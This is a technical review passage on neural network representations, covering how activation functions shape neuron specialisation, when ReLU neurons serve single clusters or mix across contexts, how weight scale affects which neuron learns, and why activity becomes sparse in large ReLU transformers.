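*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) seems to reach a different conclusion about ReLU. It compares ReLU with tanh, a sigmoidal function that ranges from −1 to 1. The simplest task has four clusters of inputs, two in each of two classes. A network could treat the clusters within a class alike, since only the class affects the answer.

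Both the tanh and ReLU networks represented the trained classes well. In the tanh networks, hidden activity came to largely resemble the labels, and other ways of pairing up the clusters became harder to decode from it. In the ReLU networks, those other pairings became easier to decode during training, so the hidden layer still distinguished between clusters of the same class.

The difference comes from the slope of the activation function. In gradient descent, the incoming weights w of a neuron change by

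Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

where xᵢ is an input, εᵢ combines the output error with the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's weighted sum. Consider a neuron whose weighted sum is 2 for one cluster and −0.5 for another cluster of the same class. The table gives the slopes.

| Activation function | Slope for the first cluster | Slope for the second cluster |
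|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The ReLU neuron learns only from the cluster that already activates it, so its initial preference grows. The tanh neuron is close to its maximum output for the first cluster and learns about eleven times as much from the second, which evens out its responses. Some ReLU neurons end up responding to the whole class and others mainly to one cluster, depending on their random initial weights.

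Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping ReLU's output at 1. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though their hidden neurons still could not produce negative outputs. ReLU's lack of an upper limit therefore explains most of the difference between ReLU and tanh, rather than its floor at zero.

The same contrast between tanh and ReLU networks appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10 and STL-10, though its size varied. It also depends on the task, because when no straight boundary separates the classes, a single hidden layer cannot take on the structure of the labels with either function. Heavy noise in the training inputs also made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

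*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) supports the general finding with a later theory of very wide networks that learn two concepts, such as shape and colour. The analysis tests whether the direction in activation space that separates squares from circles is the same for red and blue objects. With noise-free targets, a linear network always ends with identical directions, and a sigmoidal one stays close to this result under suitable conditions. A ReLU network does so only if the inputs vary no more with the particular combination of shape and colour than with shape itself. The proof for ReLU assumes that the two concepts are equally strong in the data.

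A neuron can have a class selectivity index of 1 even if it is inactive for much of its class, so the index does not distinguish neurons that respond to one cluster from neurons that respond to the whole class. If the class were "animals" and the clusters were cats and dogs, a researcher who relied on the index might label a cat neuron "animal".

### Do the two results conflict?

Both studies find that an activation function with a ceiling makes many neurons share similar class-related responses, while ReLU allows neurons to differ more. The studies disagree about whether strongly tuned ReLU neurons represent whole classes or parts of them. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found neurons that represent whole classes, whereas many of the ReLU neurons that Alleman and colleagues studied responded most strongly to one cluster within a class.

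The preference for small weights can explain much of this difference. Suppose a class has two clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles, and the output should be 1 for both. (Dividing the output by N would not change the comparison.) A neuron that covers both clusters needs incoming weights of c in each of the two directions and an output weight of 1/c. Its total squared weight is 2c² + 1/c², which is at least 2.83. Two separate neurons, one per cluster, need at least 2 each, or 4 in total. The gap widens with more clusters. For 125 inputs at right angles, as in the smaller classes of the artificial task, the minimum is about 22 for one neuron and 250 for separate neurons.

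The sampled networks are strongly biased towards small weights, which favours using one neuron for a whole class. The learning rule that Alleman and colleagues analysed has no such penalty, and each neuron's initial preference shapes what it learns. The tasks also differ. Inputs that are all at right angles to one another contain no clusters for a network to preserve, whereas images of the same digit are relatively similar.

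The two results are therefore compatible, but they lead to different expectations about ordinary ReLU networks, which are usually trained between these two regimes. Sampling networks on the four-cluster task with the scaled penalty would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the strong neurons should respond to whole classes, and any remaining information about the clusters should be in the bulk.

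## When do ReLU neurons specialise, and when do they mix?

Some specialisation by class is unsurprising in networks trained with class labels, because the labels show which inputs belong together. But Abedsoltan and colleagues found that many neurons also came to serve a single cluster in networks trained on clustered data without cluster labels. These networks had to predict a number for each input, and the rule for that number differed between clusters, as it would if house prices depended on floor area in one city and on distance to the sea in another. In other tasks, neurons serve several groups of inputs at once. The structure of the task partly determines which happens.

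### Clusters without labels

Each cluster c has a mean μ_c, which shows where its inputs lie, and a predictive direction v_c, which determines the target:

y = g_c(v_c · x) + noise

In the main experiment, each input is a list of 60 numbers and there are 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. For cluster 7, the seventh is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The next 25 are predictive numbers, one for each cluster, so the target for cluster 7 depends only on the 32nd number. All 25 predictive numbers vary equally in every cluster. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. The function g_c is a quadratic, a cubic, a sine or an S-shaped curve.

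The network had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and learned from 500,000 examples. To judge a neuron by its weights, Abedsoltan and colleagues calculate how much of its weight vector w lies in the two directions that matter for a cluster:

specialisation score = √((w · μ_c)² + (w · v_c)²) / ‖w‖

They count a neuron as specialised if its highest score for any cluster is at least 0.9. For example, a neuron with weights of 3 and 4 on the two numbers for cluster 7, and a weight of 2 on one other number, scores 5/√29, or about 0.93.

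The monosemanticity score is the share of a neuron's total squared activation that comes from the matching cluster. A score above 0.5 means that this cluster accounts for more than half of the total.

The table compares ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, and with two gated functions, ReGLU and SwiGLU. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums and multiplies one by an activation function of the other. The neuron counts as specialised only if both sets of weights match the same cluster. The fifth column is the product of the three before it and estimates how many neurons pass both tests.

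| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised (% of active) | Monosemanticity above 0.5 (% of specialised) | Neurons passing both tests | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% | about 400 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% | about 153 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% | about 172 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% | about 103 | 0.005 |

A neuron counts as "active" here if it belongs to the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 99.9% of total importance. A neuron's importance is the size of its output weight times the length of its input weight vector.

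ReLU has the lowest percentage of specialised neurons but the largest number that pass both tests, because almost all the neurons in its layer stay active. About 10% of these active neurons pass both tests. The researchers did not calculate the activity score for the 84% that failed the weight test, so some of these may also fire mainly for one cluster. The most accurate network was not the most monosemantic. SwiGLU had less than half of ReGLU's error, although more of its specialised neurons fired across clusters.

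In two further experiments, 50 clusters shared a 20-dimensional space of predictive directions, so the directions could no longer all be at right angles to each other. About 22% of the active ReLU neurons specialised when each cluster had one predictive direction, and about 24% when each had three. More than 99% of these specialised neurons had a monosemanticity score above 0.5, up from 65.7%. These experiments also used more clusters and less noise in the numbers that identify them, so the rise has no single clear cause.

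### Aligned weights do not guarantee exclusive firing

A neuron can have perfectly specialised weights and still fire for every cluster. The next table shows three possible neurons for the 25-cluster data. Each puts all its weight on the two numbers for cluster 7, so each has a specialisation score of 1.

| Weight on the cluster number | Weight on the predictive number | Bias | Fires on cluster 7 | Fires on each other cluster | Monosemanticity score |
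|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | over 99% | 50% | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 83% | 3% | 0.90 |

The first neuron does not depend on the cluster number, so its activity contains no information about the cluster. The second responds more strongly to cluster 7, but the other 24 clusters together supply more than half of its energy. The third has the same weights as the second but a different bias, which keeps its output at zero on most inputs from other clusters. The specialisation score does not depend on biases, so it cannot distinguish the second neuron from the third.

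Neurons that fire everywhere can even combine to affect only one cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues use pairs of such neurons in one proof. Suppose the number m that identifies cluster 7 is exactly 1 for that cluster's inputs and 0 for all others, and let u be the predictive number. One neuron computes ReLU(u − m) and has an output weight of +1, and the other computes ReLU(u − 2m) and has an output weight of −1.

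For every cluster except cluster 7, m is 0, so both neurons output ReLU(u) and their contributions cancel. For cluster 7, they output ReLU(u − 1) and ReLU(u − 2), which differ whenever u is above 1. Together, the neurons affect the prediction only for cluster 7. But each fires on half of the inputs from every other cluster, so a researcher who looked only at their activity would conclude that they were not specialised.

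### Why a random neuron settles on one cluster

The first theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues explains how the weights align. The theorem covers a ReLU network without biases that starts with tiny input weights and zero output weights. The network is trained by gradient flow on unlimited data, and every cluster uses the same cubic function. The clusters overlap, so it may be impossible to tell which cluster an input came from.

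As in the early phase of training on orthogonally separable classes, the network's output is so small at first that the neurons barely influence one another. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its activity correlates as strongly as possible with the target. If b is the part of its direction along a cluster's mean and ρ is the part along the predictive direction, that cluster's contribution to the correlation is proportional to

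b × exp(−b²/2) × ρ³

with a sign that training can match by choosing the sign of the output weight. The cube makes it costly to divide a neuron between clusters. If a neuron spreads its weight equally over two clusters, b and ρ both shrink by a factor of √2. Each cluster then contributes about a quarter as much as before, so the total is about half of what the neuron could achieve with one cluster. Directions that serve two clusters can be stationary points, but they are unstable, and almost every random starting direction leads to a single cluster.

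A neuron's initial direction determines which cluster it serves, and all clusters are equally likely. For 25 clusters, the theorem's bound implies that 196 neurons are enough to cover every cluster with at least 99% probability.

The theorem covers only the alignment of weights early in training. The limiting direction has a component of size 0.89 along the predictive direction and one of size 0.46 along the cluster mean. Half of the neurons lean towards the mean of their cluster. At the theorem's noise level, such a neuron fires on 68% of its own cluster's inputs and 50% of other clusters' inputs. With 25 clusters, its monosemanticity score would be about 0.08, only twice the chance level. The other half lean away from the mean and fire on only 32% of their own cluster's inputs. The theorem therefore explains the first percentage column in the table of activation functions, but not the second.

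### Does specialisation help the network learn?

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether specialisation is useful by comparing their networks with Recursive Feature Machines. These also learn which input directions matter, but learn a single set of directions for the whole dataset. The two methods performed about equally well with one or two clusters, but the networks were more accurate with 10 or 50.

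This is because the important direction changes from cluster to cluster. In the main experiment, each predictive number matters in only one of the 25 clusters. A single ranking across all clusters can separate these numbers from the irrelevant ones, but it cannot show which of them to ignore for a given input.

The second theorem shows that, as the number of clusters K grows, on the order of K⁷ examples are enough for a network's error to approach zero. No fixed power of K is enough for a Recursive Feature Machine, even if the researcher supplies the true average importance of every direction.

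For 25 clusters, K⁷ is about 6 billion, far more than the 500,000 examples in the experiment, so the theorem is more useful as evidence of a difference in scaling than as a guide to practical sample sizes. It also assumes that each input reveals its cluster exactly. The network in the theorem is the best fit among all networks with limited total squared weight. The proof constructs a specialised network with a small error, and this implies that the best fit must also predict well. It does not show that the best fit is specialised or that gradient descent would find it.

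A separate experiment shows that trained networks encode the clusters. For each input, the researchers recorded how much each active neuron contributed to the output, then sorted these profiles into K groups. Recursive Feature Machines fitted within each group were nearly as accurate as those fitted within the true clusters. The profiles include unspecialised neurons too, so the result does not show that specialised neurons alone carry the cluster information.

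Other assumptions can lead to the opposite conclusion. Abedsoltan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kawata and colleagues proved that, on similar clustered data, a mixture of experts detects the clusters but an ordinary network with comparable data and computation does not. A mixture of experts is a network with separate subnetworks and a component that chooses between them.

### How weight scale decides which neuron learns

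A neuron's starting direction can determine its role. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that the relative size of its input and output weights can matter too.

A neuron without a bias contributes a × ReLU(w · x) to the output, where a is its output weight. Doubling a and halving w leaves the contribution unchanged for every input. This freedom to rescale is the "gauge" in the title. But gradient descent updates a and w separately. The update to w is proportional to a, and an update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so w turns at a speed proportional to a/‖w‖.

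Two neurons with the same direction can contribute equally but turn at different speeds. If one has a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1, and the other has a = 0.1 and ‖w‖ = 10, both have a coefficient a‖w‖ of 1. Given the same prediction error, their coefficients change at the same speed, but the first neuron's direction changes 10,000 times as fast. Under gradient flow, a² − ‖w‖² stays constant for each neuron throughout training, so the imbalance persists.

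Wang studies how this affects a group of neurons that start out identical in function. A single ReLU neuron, the "teacher", generates the targets. Eight "student" neurons all start at 45 degrees to the teacher's direction, each with a coefficient of 1/8. The outcome depends on their scales.

| Value of a² − ‖w‖² | What the neurons learn | Final coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| +32 for all eight | all eight turn to the teacher's direction | 1/8 each |
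| +32 for one, −32 for the other seven | one turns to the teacher's direction, seven barely turn | 1 for the first, 0 for the rest |

The two networks compute the same function as each other, both before training and after it converges. The slow neurons remain at about 45 degrees to the teacher because the fast one removes the prediction error that would have made them turn. At that angle, any contribution from them would make the prediction worse, so training reduces their output weights to zero.

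The seven redundant neurons remain active, however. Their input weight vectors keep a length of about 5.66, compared with about 0.18 for the useful neuron, which produces the entire output. When their directions match an input equally well, each redundant neuron's activation is about 32 times the useful neuron's, so ranking neurons by activation would put the useful one last. The importance score of Abedsoltan and colleagues avoids this mistake because it includes the output weight.

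Rescaling a neuron without changing the network's function can change the layer's Hoyer score, but not the neuron's class selectivity index or squared-activation share.

Starting direction still matters when the scales differ. Wang also trained eight students with different starting directions on two teacher neurons, giving two students the positive imbalance and the other six the negative one. When the two students with the positive imbalance started nearer different teachers, each learned its nearer teacher's feature in all 20 runs, at all three imbalance sizes. Choosing a different pair of this kind changed which neurons learned the features. When both started nearer the same teacher, the intended outcome occurred in only 15 to 17 of the 20 runs. In some of the remaining runs, additional neurons learned part of the second feature.

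The proof of the main result assumes a large imbalance, normally distributed inputs, a single hidden layer without biases and a starting angle of at most 60 degrees. For deeper networks, Wang proves only that rescaling changes how fast a neuron turns at a given moment. Weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially, which weakens the effect over long training.

Standard initialisation draws the weights of all neurons in a layer from the same ranges, so contrasts as large as +32 and −32 are unlikely to arise by chance. The balanced initialisation in Min, Zhu and Vidal's theorem sets the imbalance to zero for every neuron. The result most strongly demonstrates that two networks can make identical predictions while dividing the computation differently among their neurons.

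### A task that produces mixed neurons

*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found mixed neurons in a task where one might expect specialised ones. Each input names one of eight objects and one of three contexts. A context could be a question such as "what does it look like?" or "what does it do?". The network must list the object's properties, some of which belong in the answer in every context and others in only one.

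In the trained ReLU network, no neuron was specific to one context, although giving each context its own neurons would have been an obvious solution. One group of neurons was active on every input, and three other groups were each active in two of the three contexts.

The researchers found these groups by matching the ReLU network to a gated deep linear network. For a given input, a ReLU layer behaves like a linear layer with some neurons switched off. In a gated linear network, the researcher specifies which neurons are on for each input, and everything else is linear. If the on-off patterns match, the two networks behave identically, and it is much easier to calculate how the gated network learns.

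The method is useful when a few on-off patterns are enough, since copying every neuron's pattern would always work but would explain nothing. Here, a gated network with four groups matched the ReLU network's loss throughout training and its outputs at the points the researchers compared. Sorting the neurons by their recorded on-off patterns recovered the same four groups.

Neurons that are active in two contexts can still produce a property in only one of them, because their contributions can cancel. Suppose an object has a property only in context 1, and each group of neurons outputs 1 for this object when active.

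| Group | Output weight | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 1 and 2 | +½ | +½ | +½ | 0 |
| Active in 1 and 3 | +½ | +½ | 0 | +½ |
| Active in 2 and 3 | −½ | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Total | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No single group represents context 1, and without the third group the property would wrongly appear at half strength in the other two contexts. As with the cancelling pairs in the cluster data, the network produces an output for one set of inputs using neurons that also fire for other inputs.

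### Why shared neurons learn first

Jarvis and colleagues attribute the mixing to learning speed. The time a linear group takes to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets, calculated over the examples for which the group is active. In this task, leaving out examples, input features or output properties cannot strengthen the main correlation, so the group that uses all of them learns first. The other groups then fit the remaining error.

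A single ReLU layer also limits which groups of inputs a neuron can fire for. For instance, no neuron can fire for object A in context 2 and object B in context 1 while staying silent for the other two combinations. Each pair of inputs contains both objects and both contexts once, so the neuron's weighted sums for the two inputs add up to the same total in either pair. But to fire for only the first pair, the neuron would need a positive total for that pair and a zero or negative total for the second.

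This leaves two main options for the remaining groups, which could be active in one context or in two. The researchers settled this by simulation. Groups active in two contexts learned faster and matched the ReLU network. When the researchers trained all six possible groups together, those limited to one context never became active. The advantage of two contexts over one is therefore a numerical finding about particular datasets, not a general theorem.

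The same principle of learning speed can also favour more specialised neurons. In another example, the network must classify four points. A point belongs to the positive class if its first two coordinates have different signs. Its third coordinate is Δ for the positive class and −Δ for the negative one. A network can use one group of neurons per class, which relies on the third coordinate, or one group per point, which uses all three. The speeds are proportional to

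- one group per class: Δ/2
- one group per point: √(1/8 + Δ²/16)

When Δ is 1, neurons that serve a whole class learn faster than neurons that serve single points, with speeds of 0.50 and 0.43. When Δ is 0.5, the single-point neurons learn faster, at 0.38 compared with 0.25. The speeds are equal when Δ is √(2/3), or about 0.82, and simulated ReLU networks followed the faster solution both above and below this value. Class neurons therefore form only when the classes are far enough apart, even though a simple boundary between the classes exists whenever Δ is above zero.

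### More contexts and another layer

Jarvis and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and five contexts. With C contexts, the network again had one group of neurons that was always active and C groups that were each active in all contexts but one. Neurons in these C groups therefore became less specific as the number of contexts grew. If one of them fires equally strongly in every context where it is active, its selectivity index, calculated over contexts instead of classes, is 1/(2C − 3). This falls from 0.33 with three contexts to 0.14 with five.

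The layer is not sparse either. With three contexts and groups of equal size, each input activates three of the four groups, or 75% of the neurons. With five contexts, each input activates five of six groups, or 83%.

A second hidden layer lets neurons respond to combinations of objects and contexts that a single layer cannot separate, but the trained network did not form context-specific neurons. Every neuron in the first layer was active on every input, so that layer was linear, and the neurons in the second layer formed the same four groups as before. The evidence is weaker here because the timing of learning varied over 100 runs. The gated network reproduced the typical course of training and the range of variation, but some runs of both networks failed to learn the best features exactly.

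The theory assumes that the weights align early in training with the main correlations in the data, but the second layer made this alignment less reliable. The theory is also informative only when a few groups describe the network. If a network trained on photographs needed thousands of on-off patterns, the gated version would be as hard to interpret as the original.

### Conditions for each outcome

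Part of the contrast between clusters and contexts comes from how the studies measure specialisation. Abedsoltan and colleagues first select neurons by their weights, while Jarvis and colleagues group them by when they are active. A neuron with weights aligned to one cluster but activity in all of them would count as specialised in the first study but belong to the always-active group in the second.

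The tasks also differ in how useful shared neurons are. In the cluster data, the predictive direction for one cluster is of little use for another. In the context task, the same eight objects recur in every context and keep some of their properties, so neurons can be useful in several contexts. The shared neurons for similar garments in Forward-Forward networks would fit this explanation, though nobody has shown that learning speed caused them.

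Reuse is still only a plausible explanation for mixing. In the 50-cluster experiments, neurons specialised even though predictive directions from different clusters overlapped, but the overlap was slight, since random directions in 20 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.2. A stronger test would make the predictive directions increasingly similar and track both the specialisation and monosemanticity scores. If reuse causes mixing, neurons should begin to serve several clusters as the directions converge.

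All the experiments behind the predictions in the table used synthetic data.

| Condition | Predicted outcome | How the study judges it | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cluster has its own predictive direction, and initial weights are small | each neuron's weights align with one cluster early in training, but exclusive firing is not guaranteed | weights, then activity | artificial clusters |
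| Identical neurons have equal weight scales | all share the feature | weights | one artificial teacher neuron |
| One of several identical neurons has a much larger output weight than input weight, and the rest have the reverse | one learns the feature and the rest become redundant | weights | one artificial teacher neuron |
| The same objects recur in several contexts | neurons are active in all contexts, or in all but one | activity | artificial objects and contexts |
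| Two classes are far apart along one direction | neurons serve a whole class | activity | four artificial points |
| The same two classes are close together | neurons serve single inputs | activity | four artificial points |

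## Why is activity sparse in large ReLU networks?

Large ReLU networks often become sparse during ordinary training, without a goodness function or a penalty on activity. Li and colleagues documented this in transformers, which divide their input into tokens (words, word fragments or image patches). In each layer, an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block passes each token separately through a hidden layer of neurons. The usual measure of sparsity is the share of these neurons that are active, which is about 50% before training.

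After training, the share of neurons active for each token averaged about 3% in the text model T5-Base and 6.3% in the image classifier ViT-B/16. Both models have 3,072 neurons per feed-forward block, so a typical token activated about 90 neurons per block in T5 and 190 in ViT. Individual T5 layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. T5 was almost equally sparse on text outside its training data, and further training on question answering changed its sparsity little.

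Larger models activated a smaller percentage of their neurons. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers activated less than 1% of their neurons, while shallower versions stayed above 1% in every layer. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage, but the number of active neurons rose.

### Sparse activity with nothing to learn

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity might come from structure in the data, with each meaningful group of inputs needing only a few neurons. They retrained ViT on three versions of ImageNet-21k, a dataset of 14 million images in 21,000 classes, altered to destroy that structure.

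| Training data | What the network can still learn | Share of active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| real images, random labels | which arbitrary label belongs to which image | under 10% in every layer |
| random pixels in place of each image | which label belongs to which pattern of noise | under 10% in every layer |
| new random pixels and labels at every step | nothing | about 10% to 20% in the middle layers, lower than normal in the first four |

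Activity remained far below the initial 50% in all three cases, but the changes affected individual layers. With random pixels, for example, the first four layers became sparser than with real images, and the last few became denser.

Li and colleagues also trained networks with a single hidden layer on an endless supply of random images and labels, and almost no neurons stayed active. No network can beat guessing on such data, so ignoring the input does not hurt performance, and inactive neurons are a simple way to ignore it. The sparsest layers in these experiments had therefore learned nothing about their inputs.

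A low share of active neurons is therefore not evidence of meaningful specialisation. Class selectivity is not sufficient evidence either, since van Meegen and Sompolinsky's ReLU networks formed a strong neuron for each class in a task with random labels. The active neurons in a normally trained transformer could still be meaningful despite the controls. Li and colleagues counted how many neurons fired but did not test whether images of the same class activated the same ones.

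### The first training step

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training process itself. Before training, the output weights are random, so an active neuron adds only noise to the output, and weakening it tends to reduce the error. With a squared-error loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the weighted sum of an active neuron i is

Σⱼ hⱼ (vⱼ · vᵢ) − y · vᵢ

where hⱼ is the activation of neuron j, vⱼ is its vector of output weights and y is the target. On average over random output weights, every term vanishes except hᵢ‖vᵢ‖². This term is positive, so gradient descent lowers the neuron's weighted sum. On average, the first step therefore acts like lowering goodness on every input. Li and colleagues proved that cross-entropy also pushes active neurons downwards.

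The theorem covers only the last hidden layer and the first training step. After that step, the output weights depend on the training data, and an active neuron may contribute something useful. In T5, the share of active neurons kept falling and then levelled off, which the theorem does not explain.

The early pressure also doesn't always produce a sparse network. In ResNets trained on ImageNet, more than 10% of neurons stayed active in every layer. In MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, more than half stayed active in the blocks that mix information between patches. The networks that Tosato and colleagues trained with cross-entropy ended up denser than an untrained layer.

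### Noise and flat minima

Another group of explanations attributes sparse activity to noise. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) found that noisy labels lead to sparse activity, in experiments ranging from a single neuron to a standard convolutional network. It also warned that very noisy data might "destroy" a ReLU network during training. Li and colleagues found that activity in ViT became sparser as they raised the share of random labels to 70%.

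Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding noise to training examples also makes activity sparser, and they interpreted sparsity as resistance to noise. If a neuron's weighted sum is well below zero, a small disturbance to the input leaves its output at zero, so the neuron passes none of the noise on.

Ordinary training is also noisy, because each update uses a small random batch of examples. Many researchers believe this noise drives networks towards flat minima, where the loss is low and small changes to the weights barely raise it. Silent neurons help make a minimum flat, because a small change to their incoming weights usually leaves their output at zero.

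In two 2023 studies of this connection, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that sharpness-aware training, which explicitly searches for flat minima, also pushes activity lower, and that the noise of ordinary training produces sparsity in a simplified two-layer network. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to deep networks by deriving bounds that link sparsity to flatness. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then derived an exact equation for this link.

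| Explanation | Network | Part of training | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| random output weights (Li and colleagues) | last hidden layer only | first step | ordinary |
| resistance to noise (Bricken and colleagues) | deep | all | noise added to the inputs |
| sharpness-aware training (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | two layers | all | explicit search for flat minima |
| noise from random batches (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | two layers, simplified | all | ordinary |
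| flatness equation (Peng and colleagues) | deep | all | ordinary |

The last explanation has the weakest assumptions, but it relies on measurements to complete the argument.

### An equation for the number of active neurons

The equation of Peng and colleagues follows from how a ReLU neuron learns. Let x be the input to a feed-forward block, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to a neuron's activation. If the neuron is active, the gradient for its incoming weights is g times x, and the squared length of that gradient is g²‖x‖². If the neuron is silent, the gradient is zero. The squared gradient for the whole layer is therefore the number of active neurons times their average value of g²‖x‖². Rearranging, and averaging over the training data, gives

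number of active neurons = F / (average of g²‖x‖² over active neurons)

where F is the average squared gradient for the layer's incoming weights. Dividing both sides by the width of the layer gives the share of active neurons.

The link to flatness comes from the cross-entropy loss, for which F equals the sum of two curvatures. One is the curvature of the loss itself, and the other is the average curvature of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, divided by that probability. Peng and colleagues call the sum "augmented flatness", although a lower value means a flatter surface. In a transformer, many tokens share the same weights and their gradients can cancel, so the researchers calculate F for an equivalent network with a separate copy of the weights for each token.

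If F is 3 and g²‖x‖² averages 0.01 over the active neurons, the layer has 300 active neurons. If F doubles to 6 and the average rises fourfold to 0.04, the number of active neurons falls to 150.

Peng and colleagues measured this pattern in ViT-Base on CIFAR10 and ImageNet-1K, a smaller version of ImageNet. Both F and the denominator rose during training, especially at the beginning, but the denominator rose faster. Late in training on ImageNet-1K, activity became somewhat denser again. The researchers suspect that the normalisation layers had shrunk the inputs to the feed-forward blocks, which would slow the denominator's growth.

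The rise in F fits poorly with the simplest version of the flat-minimum account, because by this measure the surface became less flat while activity became sparser. The equation also holds for dense networks, so it does not by itself explain why a network becomes sparse. An explanation would also have to show why the denominator grows faster than F, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for this. They conjecture that training can do little to improve flatness except by increasing sparsity, and that it tends to get trapped in sparse solutions because they are flatter.

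### Testing the equation by changing the network

Peng and colleagues also used the equation to design sparser networks. They made three changes.

- They kept the scale factors in the normalisation layers at 1 or above, to keep the inputs to the feed-forward blocks large.
- They added a separate trainable bias to each token before each feed-forward block, to increase the noise that is thought to favour flat minima.
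- They replaced ReLU with a function that equals x + x²/2 for positive x and zero otherwise. Its slope grows with x, which raises the denominator.

The table gives the share of active neurons on test data.

| Model and training data | Original | Modified | Relative reduction | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet-1K | 8.7% | 5.5% | 37% | accuracy 77.35% to 76.77% |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54% | accuracy 54.81% to 54.60% |
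| T5-Base, C4 (web text) | 29.9% | 18.0% | 40% | loss 4.88 to 4.78 |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet-1K | 5.7% | 4.1% | 28% | accuracy 79.75% to 79.82% |
| ViT-Base, part of LAION-400M | 9.2% | 7.5% | 18% | loss 0.984 to 1.067 |

The abstract reports improvements of at least 36% in inference sparsity. This fits the first three rows, but the other two models improved less. The original T5-Base also activated about ten times as many of its neurons as the T5-Base that Li and colleagues trained, although both were trained for 100,000 steps. A percentage for a named architecture therefore means little without the training details.

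The results support the equation as a practical guide, but the researchers made all three changes at once and trained each model only once. Sparsity improved much less in a separate ViT run without the limits on the scale factors and biases, though that run also differed in other settings. In T5, the limit on the scale factors made little difference.

Peng and colleagues tested whether training favours zero output itself, using ViT-Base with activation functions that have a flat section at a nonzero output. In most feed-forward blocks, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat section, where the slope is zero, even though most activations were not zero. Training seems to move neurons to where small changes in their weighted sums have no effect, which in a ReLU network is where they output zero.

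### Layers differ, and some neurons switch off for good

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 ReLU neurons in each feed-forward block. They recorded how many neurons fired for each token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Layer | Active per token | Active at least once in the batch | Switched off during training |
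|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 10.6% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3.8% |

The first and last layers have similar shares of active neurons per token. In the first layer, most neurons never fire, and each token activates about 31% of the rest. In the last layer, almost all neurons fire for at least some tokens, and each token activates about 3% of them. The first layer is therefore sparse mostly because many of its neurons are unused, while the last layer is sparse because different tokens activate different neurons.

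Neurons that are silent early in training can become active later. In the last layer, 12.2% of neurons were silent in the first batch but active by the end. Later in training, silence was effectively permanent. After 50,000 of one million training steps, Wild and Anderson forced every neuron that was silent in the current batch to stay at zero. This removed about 30% of all neurons and had no statistically detectable effect on accuracy. When they removed a random 30% instead, performance collapsed.

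Wild and Anderson doubt the usual explanation for dead neurons, which is that an unusually large weight update switches them off by accident. Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did soon afterwards. The learning rate does matter, though, because when they cut its peak from 0.003 to 0.001, the share of first-layer neurons in use rose from 13% to 37%.

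The unused neurons are not simply surplus capacity either. In another experiment, Wild and Anderson retrained the model after narrowing each layer to the number of neurons it had used before. The new first layer used only 18% of its neurons, and the model performed substantially worse.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no dead neurons in the first layer of T5. The smaller batch does not explain the difference, because 99% of the T5 neurons fired on more than 1% of tokens and would almost certainly have fired at least once in a batch of 8,192. The two models differ in width, architecture and training, so either result may be a poor guide to another network.

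### Language models without plain ReLU

Few recent language models use plain ReLU, but some use squared ReLU, which outputs zero for the same inputs. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.7% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. *SparSEEty* (2026) found that the average neuron in several ReLU and squared-ReLU models fired on between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model.

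Gated layers can be sparse too if the gate uses ReLU. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a language model with such layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Without a penalty on activity, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each feed-forward block were active, or about 16%. With a mild L1 penalty, the average fell below 30, while mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%. Under the same penalty, the average was 39 neurons in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 in one with 2 billion.

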